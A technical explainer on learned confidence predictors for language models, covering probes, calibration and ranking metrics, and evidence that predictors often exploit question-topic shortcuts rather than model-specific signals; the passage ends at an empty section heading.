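# Do learned confidence predictors for language models work on new datasets, or do they track the topic of the question?

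## What is a learned confidence predictor, and how is it scored?

A learned confidence predictor is a classifier that estimates the probability that a language model's answer to a question is correct. A language model's false answers read as fluently as its true ones, so the tone of an answer doesn't show whether it is right. With usable probabilities, a system could hold back doubtful answers or pass them to a person. To build a predictor, researchers collect answers from the language model, mark each one right or wrong, and train the classifier to predict the marks. The classifier learns whatever separates right from wrong answers in that collection, but something quite different may separate them in another collection.

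### From questions to a probability

Training a confidence predictor requires a set of questions with known answers. Two common sets are TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The language model answers every question. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) used one answer per question, generated by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used 30 answers per question, sampled at random from the model's distribution. If 20 of the 30 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", which is equivalent to a target of about 0.67.

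The next step is to grade the answers. A program can grade multiple-choice answers by comparing letters, but free text is harder. A string comparison rejects "NYC" where the key has "New York City", and it accepts a rambling answer that happens to contain the right words. Kapoor and colleagues compared graders on free-text answers in five MMLU subjects, using their own grading as the standard. String matching gave estimates of the model's accuracy that differed from the human estimates by 16.8 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 4.5 for GPT-4. GPT-4's error also varied by subject. It was off by 1.0 point in chemistry and 14.5 in philosophy. Grading errors that vary by subject end up in the correctness labels, and a classifier trained on those labels will learn them.

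The third step is to record a signal from the language model for each answer. Most work uses hidden states, the long vectors of numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token. Other signals are attention weights, which measure how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, and the probabilities the model gives to the tokens it writes. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 19 signals of these kinds and mixtures of them from the same greedy answers.

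Last comes the classifier. In the simplest case it is linear: it multiplies the signal h by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1,

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for an answer marked right and −log(1 − p) for one marked wrong. The loss is therefore much larger when the classifier is confidently wrong than when p is near 0.5. For a new answer, the researcher records the same signal and runs the classifier once to get p.

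A well-known design is SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), from Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). It feeds the last token's hidden state at one chosen layer, a vector of 4,096 numbers in the two models they studied, to a small neural network. The network has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units followed by a sigmoid (the σ above), and five passes over the training data are enough to train it. SAPLMA is a probe, which is a predictor that reads a model's internal activations without changing the model.

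### What goes into the predictor, and what it may change

Some predictors estimate confidence before the model answers. The standard example is P(IK), for "I know", which Kadavath and colleagues define as the probability that a model's sampled answer to a given question will be correct. They read it at the last token of the question. A model with 52 billion parameters gave a P(IK) of 18% for an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. Every answer to the same question gets the same score, so P(IK) cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that the model knows the answer in a strict sense. Kadavath and colleagues report Owain Evans's example that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four by picking at random.

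Other predictors run after the model has answered and take the answer as part of their input. Kapoor and colleagues, who call their target P(correct), give the predictor both the question and the proposed answer. A predictor with this input could learn to detect when an answer fits the question poorly, but it may instead learn from the words of the question alone.

Confidence predictors also differ in how much of the language model is retrained. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the entire model along with the small output layer that produces the P(IK) score, so P(IK) is not strictly a probe. Kapoor and colleagues trained far fewer parameters by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The layer then computes with W + BA. At the rank of 8 they used, B and A together have about 65,000 parameters for a 4,096 by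 4,096 matrix W, which has 16.8 million. They compared this method with a probe on the frozen model and with LoRA + Prompt, which asks the adapted model whether the answer is correct and has it choose between two tokens standing for "no" and "yes". A probe adds almost no computation at the time of use because the model computes its hidden states anyway, whereas the LoRA versions need a second run with different weights.

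### Two tasks under one name

Papers on this subject often switch, with little warning, between predicting whether the model's own answer is right and telling whether a statement supplied by someone else is true. SAPLMA began with supplied statements. Azaria and Mitchell built 6,084 sentences on six topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements, mostly from tables. For example, the row for hydrogen gives a true sentence about its atomic number, and a number from another row gives a false one ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with LLaMA 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing.

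They then had OPT-6.7b write sentences, and three people checked 245 of them. The same design, now trained on all six topics, reached 56% to 64% accuracy on these sentences, depending on the layer. Part of the drop comes from the cut-off, as the arithmetic below shows. A more basic reason to expect a drop is that false sentences from a shuffled table are often absurd, while a model's own false sentences are ones it assigned enough probability to generate. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that such samples lie close to the model's own boundary between valid and invalid, and they found that models of every size could judge the answers of smaller models more easily.

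*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applies SAPLMA to supplied true and false statements. *LUMOS* (2026) uses it on multiple-choice questions, attaching each of the four options to the question, scoring the four strings and taking the highest as the prediction. Neither result directly measures how well a probe would do on answers the model wrote itself. In Azaria and Mitchell's tables, each topic has about as many true sentences as false ones, so the topic alone doesn't help predict whether a sentence is true. A model's own answers, however, are right more often in some subjects than in others, so a probe can use the topic shortcut, predicting correctness from a subject's average accuracy.

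### Scores that need no training

A trained predictor has to beat scores that anyone can compute without graded answers. The plainest is maximum sequence probability (MSP), the probability the language model gives to its own answer y after the question x:

MSP = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_(L−1)).

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with length. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73, and ten give 0.35, even if the longer answer is no worse. The probability is also lower when the same answer can be phrased in many ways, because it is split among the phrasings.

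Token entropy uses the model's whole probability distribution at each step, not just the probability of the token it picked. For one step, it is −Σ p log p over the vocabulary, which is zero when the model puts all the probability on one token and high when the probability is spread over many. The usual score averages this entropy over all steps in the answer.

To measure P(True), a researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability the model assigns to "True". Kadavath and colleagues got good results with a 52-billion-parameter model, especially when the prompt contained worked examples and several of the model's other attempts. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) found that P(True) was mostly no better than chance in models of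 7 and 12 billion parameters. They think the models may have been too small.

Finally, one can ask the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. Kapoor and colleagues sampled ten answers and had another language model count how many matched the greedy answer, which the model produces by always picking its most probable token. Semantic entropy refines this method by grouping the sampled answers by meaning and computing an entropy over the groups, so that "Washington" and "George Washington" do not count as disagreement. Both methods require generating several answers instead of one. The sampler settings also matter, because greedy sampling gives the same answer every time.

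### Ranking, calibration and rejection

Suppose a model has answered six questions, three of them correctly, and two predictors have scored the answers.

| Answer | Mark | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 2 | right | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 4 | right | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.20 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer gets a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one:

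AUROC = (pairs in the correct order + ½ × tied pairs) / (number right × number wrong).

This example has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. Predictor A orders all of them correctly except answers 3 and 4, so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Predictor B ranks the answers in the same order, so its AUROC is also 0.89. Chance level is 0.5. The pairs come from the whole test set, so many will compare an answer from an easy subject with one from a hard subject.

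Expected calibration error (ECE) asks something else, namely whether answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. One sorts the N answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin b by the number n_b of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average confidence in b − accuracy in b|.

Ten bins are usual, but for six answers two will do. Predictor A's three highest scores average 0.90, and two of those three answers are right, which leaves a gap of 0.23. Its three lowest average 0.75 with one right, a gap of 0.42. The ECE is the mean of the two, about 0.33. For Predictor B the averages are 0.67 and 0.33, exactly the accuracies, so its ECE is 0. A predictor that gave 0.5 to all six answers would also have an ECE of 0, and an AUROC of 0.5, which makes it perfectly calibrated and useless for choosing between answers. (Papers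 do not even bin alike. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each bin, while Kapoor and colleagues and Srey and colleagues use bins of equal width.)

SAPLMA behaved rather like Predictor A on sentences that OPT generated. With the 28th layer, its AUROC was 0.76, but its accuracy was only 64% when Azaria and Mitchell counted every score above 0.5 as "true". The scores were too high, so the classifier called roughly 70% of the sentences true when 48.6% were. Moving the cut-off to 0.88 raised accuracy to 71%, but they had to use 30% of the hand-checked sentences to find that cut-off. Someone with a new dataset and no graded answers could not have done this.

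The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) measures how much one gains by discarding the least confident answers. One drops answers one by one from the bottom, plots the average quality of the rest, and compares the area A under this curve with the area for random dropping and for an oracle that always drops the worst answer first:

PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random).

A PRR of 0 is chance, 1 matches the oracle, and a negative value is worse than dropping answers at random. For Predictor A, the average quality with six, five, four, three, two and one answers left is 0.50, 0.60, 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1. The oracle would have 1 in place of the 0.67, and random dropping stays at 0.50. Using sums in place of areas, the gains over random dropping total 1.52 for Predictor A and 1.85 for the oracle, so PRR is 1.52/1.85, or 0.82. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware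 Attention Heads* (2025) stops the curve once half the answers are gone, on the ground that nobody would reject more in practice. By that rule the same six answers give 0.61, so PRR figures are comparable only when the cut-off is the same.

Unlike AUROC, PRR also works when quality is a matter of degree, as it is for summaries and translations. Vashurin and colleagues used PRR to show that MSP does worse on longer outputs. Averaged over their tasks and two models, MSP's PRR was 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters and 0.26 for outputs of more than 210 characters.

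### Near and far shift

All these measures depend on the test data. An in-distribution test uses new items from the training dataset, and an out-of-distribution test uses items from a different one. Dataset shift is any difference between a predictor's training data and the data people later apply it to, and it comes in degrees. Azaria and Mitchell's held-out topics are a mild case, since most of the sentences about cities and animals come from the same kind of template. A near shift usually means a move to another dataset of the same kind, such as from TriviaQA to the science questions of SciQ. A far shift is a move to another task, such as from answering questions to summarising news articles.

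Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, arranged five training conditions for each test dataset along this scale. The first is in-distribution training. The smallest shift is leave-one-out, where the probe trains on a mixture of datasets from the same task and another task, excluding the test dataset. In the other three, in order of increasing shift, the probe trains on a single dataset from the same task, several datasets from a different task, or a single dataset from a different task. Every condition uses 1,800 training examples, so a larger training set cannot explain a better score.

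Papers differ on what counts as a different task. Stacey and colleagues divide their data into question answering and summarisation. Srey and colleagues use only question answering and divide it by the form of the answer, which can be short free text, yes-or-no verification, or multiple choice. A probe trained on TriviaQA and tested on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ has therefore changed tasks under Srey and colleagues' division, but not under Stacey and colleagues', where both datasets are question answering.

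## How can a predictor score well by recognising the topic alone?

A predictor can easily rely on topic because the wording of a question usually reveals its subject. A question that contains "oxidation" is probably about chemistry, and one that contains "dynasty" is probably about history. A classifier that learns these word associations can give higher scores to questions from the language model's stronger subjects. Its predictions will then beat chance even if it has no information about whether the model has stored the particular fact asked for.

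In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) divide the information a predictor can use into two kinds. Question-side information, such as the question's subject or format, is the same whichever model answers, while model-side information depends on the particular model. They measured how often LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, was right in each domain of ParaRel, a set of short factual questions. Each domain covers one kind of relation, such as a person's field of work. The model was right on 54% of the questions overall, but its accuracy in single domains tends towards 0% or 100%. A predictor can therefore often tell whether the model will be right just by recognising the domain.

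### Two topics with different accuracies

Suppose a dataset has 100 chemistry questions and 100 history questions, and the model answers 80 of the chemistry questions and 30 of the history questions correctly. A predictor that always outputs the overall accuracy, 0.55, has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.688. If it outputs 0.8 for chemistry and 0.3 for history, the loss falls to 0.556, so training favours these outputs. A linear probe can produce them if one direction in the hidden state separates the two subjects. For example, if the value along that direction is 1 for chemistry and 0 for history, the probe needs a weight of 2.23 and a constant of −0.85, since σ(1.38) is about 0.8 and σ(−0.85) is about 0.3.

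This predictor is perfectly calibrated. Of the answers it scores at 0.8, 80% are right, and of those it scores at 0.3, 30% are right, so its ECE is 0. Its AUROC looks respectable too. There are 110 right answers and 90 wrong ones, which makes 9,900 pairs. In 80 × 70 = 5,600 pairs the right answer comes from chemistry and the wrong one from history, and the predictor orders these correctly. In 30 × 20 = 600 pairs it is the other way round, and the predictor orders them wrongly. The other 3,700 pairs are ties, because both answers come from the same subject:

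AUROC = (5,600 + ½ × 3,700) / 9,900 = 0.75.

Within chemistry every answer has the same score, so the AUROC there is 0.5, and the same holds within history.

The score of 0.75 has some practical value as long as the mix of questions stays the same. If a person answers every history question and the model answers only the chemistry questions, the accuracy of the model answers that are kept rises from 55% to 80%.

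| Test data | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 0.75 | 0 |
| Chemistry only, model accuracy 0.8 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Harder chemistry only, model accuracy 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| Original questions, model with the two strengths reversed | 0.25 | 0.5 |

On the chemistry-only test, the stated confidence is still right on average, but it no longer helps anyone choose between answers. On the harder chemistry set, the predictor still assigns 0.8 to answers that are right 40% of the time, so its confidence is 0.4 too high. Adjusting for the lower accuracy would correct the confidence values but leave the AUROC at 0.5.

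The last row applies the predictor to a different model, which gets 30 chemistry questions and 80 history questions right. Now only 600 pairs are in the correct order and 5,600 are in the wrong order, so the score is (600 + 1,850) / 9,900, or 0.25, which is worse than guessing. A user who discarded the low-scoring answers would be discarding mostly correct ones.

### What a pooled AUROC averages

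The same bookkeeping works for any number of topics. Let r_s be the number of right answers in topic s and w_t the number of wrong answers in topic t, with R and W the totals over all topics. Let A_st be the chance that a right answer from topic s gets a higher score than a wrong answer from topic t, with ties counting half. Then

AUROC = Σ_s Σ_t [(r_s × w_t) / (R × W)] × A_st.

The weights in square brackets add up to 1, so the pooled AUROC is a weighted average over pairs of topics. Terms with s = t measure ranking within a topic, and the rest compare answers from different topics. In the example, pairs of answers from the same topic have a weight of 0.37 and an A of 0.5. Pairs with a right chemistry answer and a wrong history answer have a weight of 0.57 and an A of 1, so they contribute 0.57 of the total of 0.75.

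Within-topic pairs matter less to a pooled AUROC as the number of topics grows. With K topics of equal size, they make up at most 1/K of all pairs. If MMLU's 57 subjects were equally large, fewer than 2% of the pairs would compare two answers from the same subject.

A predictor that ignores topic can also get a high pooled score. Suppose it ranks a right answer above a wrong one 75% of the time, whichever subjects the two come from. Every A_st is then 0.75, so the pooled AUROC is also 0.75, the same as the topic-only predictor's. On the chemistry-only test, it would still score 0.75, while the topic-only predictor would fall to 0.5. Computing AUROC separately within each topic would have shown this difference from the start, but a stable estimate requires enough right and wrong answers in every topic.

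The formula applies to any grouping of questions, not just school subjects, if accuracy differs between the groups and a classifier can recognise them. Questions could be grouped by format, for example, or by the dataset they came from.

### Three shortcuts in question-answering datasets

Seo and colleagues went looking for such groupings in five datasets of short factual questions and describe three main ones.

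Incomplete answer keys can let a predictor score well by recognising the topic alone. ParaRel asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics", though he also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. If this happens often enough with field-of-work questions, a predictor can lower its loss by giving all of them a low score. Completing the key would remove that advantage. SimpleQuestions has worse cases, such as a question that asks for "a TV action show" and accepts a single title. Mintaka mostly avoids the problem by adding constraints until only one answer fits, as in a question about the director of *Goodfellas* who also attended New York University's film school.

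A predictor that uses the domain shortcut judges an answer by its subject, as in the chemistry-and-history case. Seo and colleagues give the example of a model that is weak in history but knows about Abraham Lincoln. A predictor that goes by subject will mark the model's answers about Lincoln as doubtful, along with its other history answers. A confidence score would be most useful in such cases, because the subject average is wrong for them.

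A predictor can also score well by recognising the question type, because a model that guesses is right about half the time on yes-or-no questions but almost never on open ones. On Mintaka, LLaMA-3-8B was right on 73% of yes-or-no questions and 40% of questions with numerical answers, with names, dates and other strings in between. (The paper also reports rates of 68% and 85% for the two question types in HotpotQA, but these are inconsistent with the overall accuracy of 33% it gives for that dataset, so the Mintaka figures are safer to use.) Other groups include questions whose answers change over time, such as a politician's age, and questions of taste, which have no correct answer.

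If probes use these groupings, their scores should fall when the groupings stop helping. On ParaRel, a probe on LLaMA-3-8B had an AUROC of 0.89 when the test questions came from the same domains as the training questions, and 0.70 when they came from other domains. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 0.90 and 0.69. Removing HotpotQA's comparison questions, which ask for a yes or no or offer two options, lowered the AUROC of the smaller model's probe from 0.81 to 0.73. The effect was smaller on Mintaka, where the probe's AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.76 without yes-or-no and numerical questions, and to 0.73 when the test domains were also new.

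The domain shortcut may not explain all of the large drop on ParaRel. The probe may also extract model-side information less accurately when the questions are of an unfamiliar kind. Seo and colleagues trained a second predictor on the question text alone to estimate the question-side share separately.

### Evidence at the level of words

If a question's vocabulary reveals its topic, a classifier given only the words, without their order, should predict correctness fairly well. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They took 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and graded the answers of 15 language models. For each question, they looked up every word in GloVe, a fixed table that gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts, and averaged the vectors. A random forest, a classifier built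 from many decision trees, then used this average to predict whether a given model would be right.

They compared it with two other predictors. One was a language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the full text of the questions. The other was a random forest that received 19 ratings of each question, such as how much logical reasoning it demands and how hard its answer is to guess. The AUROCs below are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

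| Input to the predictor | New questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Full question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 19 ratings of the question's demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the word averages came within 0.04 of a fine-tuned language model. On unseen benchmarks they were no better than chance, and for some models they were worse. For GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.40. This resembles the last row of the two-topic table, except that here the model stays the same and the link between vocabulary and success changes.

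Some of the fall below 0.5 may come from how leaving out a benchmark changes the average accuracy in the training data. Leaving out an easy benchmark lowers that average, so the predictor tends to give the benchmark's questions scores that are too low. Leaving out a hard one does the opposite. This effect alone can push AUROC below chance when a single value is computed over all the held-out benchmarks.

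The difficulty ratings in the bottom row of the table also come from the question alone, but they lost much less on new benchmarks than the word averages did. A predictor without any input from the model can therefore still do better than one that relies on vocabulary. The ratings do contain some information about the subject, since five of the 19 are for areas of knowledge.

Results are much weaker inside a single benchmark. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, for 41 language models. They tried four representations of the question text: counts of short word sequences, two kinds of word vectors, and OpenAI embeddings, which represent the whole text as one vector. Most of the 492 combinations of model, representation and classifier scored slightly above or below chance, and only a few came near an AUROC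 of 0.7. No representation was consistently better than the others, even though the OpenAI embeddings are far more sophisticated than word counts.

The AUROC formula may explain why the two studies differ. Zhou and colleagues pooled 20 benchmarks that vary widely in format and difficulty, so the two answers in most pairs come from very different groups. MMLU-Pro has one format and probably a narrower spread of accuracies between its subjects, so recognising the topic alone raises the score less. Topic recognition can therefore account for anything from very little to a large part of a score, depending on the collection of questions.

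These experiments represent each question as a whole, using an average or a set of counts. Neither paper lists the words its classifiers relied on, and published work that traces a correctness prediction back to single words is hard to find. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) does use single words and word pairs, but to predict which option in a multiple-choice question is correct. Its classifiers did this with good accuracy on many benchmarks. This shows how much a benchmark's wording can reveal about the answers, but not that a confidence predictor uses that information. It is plausible that probes react to particular topic words, but the direct evidence concerns whole questions.

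### Evidence from features inside the model

Researchers can also look for the shortcut in the hidden state. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts a hidden state into a much longer vector, with almost every entry zero, and then reconstructs the hidden state from that vector. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers use features because many respond to something a person can name.

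Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, used such features to separate a model's uncertainty from its errors. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on about 7,000 MMLU questions and measured uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities over the four options. They classed the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain. They treated a feature as a sign of uncertainty if it was more active in uncertain right answers than in confident right ones, and as a sign of error if it was more active in confident wrong answers than in confident right ones. They found 700 features that passed only the uncertainty test, 255 that passed only the error test, and 102 that passed both.

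When the researchers switched off a single uncertainty feature, accuracy fell by as much as 10 percentage points, whereas most error-only features made almost no difference when switched off. Switching off 55 of the features that had passed both tests raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0%. The error-only features predicted correctness at close to chance. Just three of the features that had passed both tests, all from layer 18, reached an AUROC of 0.79 on held-out questions, compared with 0.81 for the entropy of the model's answer.

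The experiment doesn't hold the subject constant, so those three features may track the topic rather than the model's own signal of reliability. If Llama is often confidently wrong about law and confidently right about biology, a feature that responds to legal language will pass the test for error. Patel and colleagues call a feature "pure" if it passed only one of the two tests, and they note that it may still encode question difficulty or domain. The AUROC of 0.79 is also pooled over all of MMLU's subjects, so differences between subjects could account for much of it. However, a classifier trained on these features also worked without retraining on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, which favours a more general signal. The error-only group is also statistically shaky. The researchers did not correct for testing thousands of features, and when they split the questions at the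 median entropy instead, only 7.5% of the error-only features stayed in that group.

In *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Harshavardhan (2026) tried to remove the influence of domain by using only one dataset, PopQA. The study sampled 20 answers to each question from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and compared the 200 questions whose answers varied a lot with 200 whose answers varied little. Pairs of features that suppress each other, called rivals, were more common for the questions with more varied answers. A score based on this rivalry predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the probability of the model's top token.

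However, using only PopQA questions probably does not hold the topic fixed. The questions come from templates for different relations, such as a person's occupation or a country's capital, and a model may well be less certain about some relations than others. The difference between the two groups was by far the clearest at layer 0, the first layer tested, where the model has done little processing beyond encoding the words, as one would expect if the groups contained different kinds of question.

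A cleaner way to remove the topic cue is to give every question one right and one wrong answer, so that the two are balanced, as they are in Azaria and Mitchell's tables. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, did this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their probes separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models, so hidden states contain some information about correctness besides the topic, at least for answers that someone else supplies. It is still unclear what that information is. The signal occupied between two and eight dimensions, which the researchers could not interpret, and no single sparse-autoencoder feature explained as much as 6% of the variance. The probes also transferred poorly even without the topic cue. When trained on TruthfulQA alone, they averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three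 other datasets, depending on the model, so reliance on topic averages cannot be the only reason that probes fail on new data.

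## How much of the score can be had from the question text alone?

A probe on an ordinary dataset can use information from both the question and the model, and its AUROC doesn't show how much comes from each. To separate the two, researchers can train a predictor on the question text alone and check how close its AUROC comes to the probe's. They can also compare the probe's scores for right and wrong answers to the same question, where the topic can't help because it is the same for both.

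### A predictor that never sees the model

Seo and colleagues call the score of such a blind predictor the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). To compute it, they pass each question to sBERT, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters that turns a text into a vector reflecting its general meaning. A small neural network learns to predict from these vectors whether LLaMA-3-8B answered correctly, and its AUROC on the test questions is the AQE. For the probe, they train a network of the same design on LLaMA's hidden state at the point where the answer begins. Their estimate of the model-side contribution is

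model-side contribution ≈ AUROC of the probe − AQE.

The method assumes that sBERT can recognise a question's domain or type but is too small to store many facts. It also assumes that the few facts sBERT does store are unrelated to the ones LLaMA stores.

On ParaRel, the blind predictor reached an AUROC of 0.826 and the probe 0.888, so access to LLaMA's hidden state added only 0.06. With the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA, the figures were 0.860 and 0.899. The table also includes versions of ParaRel with some question types removed or with new test domains.

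| Test questions | Blind predictor (AQE) | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar domains | 0.826 | 0.888 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 |
| HotpotQA, all questions | 0.701 or 0.684 | 0.806 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 |
| Mintaka, all questions | 0.667 | 0.771 |
| Mintaka, no yes-or-no or numerical questions | 0.641 | 0.757 |
| Mintaka, the same but new domains | 0.616 | 0.728 |
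| Explain, familiar domains | 0.694 | 0.847 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.619 | 0.686 |

HotpotQA has two values because the paper's tables disagree. The lower one is identical to the HaluEval figure, so it is probably a copying error, but Seo and colleagues use it in their subtraction, which gives a model-side contribution of 0.12 instead of 0.10. They also print a contribution of 0.085 for Mintaka, although their own scores differ by 0.104. Despite these discrepancies, a predictor with no information about LLaMA does far better than chance on all six original datasets, including HaluEval (0.684) and SimpleQuestions (0.681).

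Accuracy is harder to interpret than AUROC here because it depends on how often LLaMA is right. On SimpleQuestions, the blind predictor correctly judged 82.4% of LLaMA's answers, but LLaMA was wrong about 80% of the time, so always predicting "wrong" would do nearly as well. On ParaRel, LLaMA was right on 54% of the questions, so the blind predictor's 73.3% is a real gain over always predicting "right".

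### Why the difference is hard to interpret

The subtraction gives the gain in AUROC from adding model-side information to a predictor that already has the question-side information. This gain shrinks as the starting score rises. Subtracting also treats the two sources' contributions as additive, which they aren't, since a useless predictor scores 0.5 and two useless predictors would sum to a perfect 1.

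A standard statistical model shows how much this matters. Suppose the two kinds of information give independent scores, each normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers. Let z be the point on the standard normal curve below which a share equal to the AUROC lies, so an AUROC of 0.5 has z = 0. The best combination of the two scores then satisfies

z(both)² = z(question)² + z(model)².

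On ParaRel's familiar domains, z is 0.939 for the blind predictor and 1.214 for the probe. The model-side score alone would have z = √(1.214² − 0.939²) = 0.77, an AUROC of 0.78, yet it would add only 0.06 to the total. On the new domains, the same calculation gives the model-side score an AUROC of 0.69. By subtraction, the model-side contribution rises from 0.06 to 0.13, and Seo and colleagues conclude that the probe makes more use of model-side information when the shortcuts are weaker. Under the normal model, however, the model-side signal gets weaker. Real signals are unlikely to be independent or normal, so 0.78 and 0.69 are only illustrations, but they show that a larger difference need not mean a stronger signal.

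Seo and colleagues present AQE as a special case of Shapley analysis, which divides a joint result among its causes by averaging each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. But they measure only the order in which model-side information is added last, when it has the least left to contribute.

The encoder may well also carry information about which questions the language model will answer correctly. An encoder trained on large amounts of text may represent famous and obscure names differently, and language models answer more questions correctly about famous people. Results on Explain, a dataset that Seo and colleagues built, suggest that something like this happens. Every item is "Please give me an explanation about" followed by a name, such as Winston Churchill or the Battle of Gettysburg. Only the name changes, so the blind predictor's score of 0.694 has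 to come from the names. Some of it probably comes from the kind of thing named, but the predictor still scores 0.619 when the test names come from other domains.

Fame counts as question-side information under the definition, since it is the same whichever model answers. But it isn't much like the topic shortcut, because models store more facts about things that many texts mention, so a predictor that recognises obscure names could remain useful in a new subject. Subtracting the AQE removes this information along with the subject averages. The subtraction can also remove too little. A small encoder may fail to capture question-side information that an 8-billion-parameter model picks up easily, such as how many steps a question requires, and the subtraction then counts it as model-side. Kapoor and colleagues' comparison of their predictors with sentence embeddings has the same problem.

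On new domains, a probe can no longer use the shortcut and must also read unfamiliar hidden states, so its fall to 0.703 on ParaRel combines two effects. The blind predictor's fall to 0.576 is also a mix, so subject may still predict accuracy in ParaRel's 16 new domains. A network trained on those domains could probably use their average accuracies too.

HotpotQA gives a cleaner test, because removing its comparison questions takes away a shortcut without moving the predictors to new domains. The blind predictor falls to 0.554, close to chance, while the probe still reaches 0.732. Under the normal model, the AUROC of the model-side score would hardly change, going from about 0.75 to 0.73. This is the best evidence in the paper that LLaMA's hidden state contains something useful that a small encoder can't get from the question.

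### Confidence from a one-word answer

A confidence score taken from the model's own token probabilities can carry less information about the topic than a hidden state, because it is one number instead of 4,096. Seo and colleagues average the probabilities of the most likely candidates for the first token of the answer, and use the training data to choose the number of candidates. With an ordinary prompt this works poorly on some datasets, because the first token often contains no factual information. When asked to explain "Breaking Dawn", LLaMA tends to begin by repeating the title, which it can do with high probability whether or not it has learned anything about the book.

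The proposed remedy, SCAO (Semantic Compression by Answering in One word), adds an instruction to answer in only one word. For "Breaking Dawn", the leading candidate for the first token then becomes "Tw", the start of "Twilight", the book's series. Its probability depends more on whether the model can recall something about the book.

| Test questions | Probe | Confidence, ordinary prompt | Confidence, one-word prompt |
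|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar domains | 0.888 | 0.710 | 0.692 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.703 | 0.595 | 0.731 |
| HotpotQA, all questions | 0.806 | 0.749 | 0.777 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.732 | 0.688 | 0.738 |
| Mintaka, all questions | 0.771 | 0.649 | 0.721 |
| Mintaka, restricted types, new domains | 0.728 | 0.692 | 0.755 |
| Explain, familiar domains | 0.847 | 0.495 | 0.629 |
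| Explain, new domains | 0.686 | 0.506 | 0.623 |

The probe does better than the one-word score on all four original datasets. Where the shortcuts are weaker, the one-word score does slightly better on the three datasets with short answers, and the same is true for the 70-billion-parameter model. Giving the network both the hidden state and the one-word probabilities produced a score of 0.761 on ParaRel's new domains, better than either alone, but 0.749 on Mintaka's, slightly below the one-word score. On Explain, the model has to write a whole passage, which a single word represents poorly.

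Seo and colleagues don't estimate a question-side share for the confidence scores because they argue that a single number is too compressed to contain information about the question. That argument goes too far, because if LLaMA is more confident in its stronger subjects, even a single number will benefit from differences between subjects, as a probe does. But the one-word score isn't trained on a particular dataset's subject averages, so its performance suffers less when those averages change.

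### Length and other surface features

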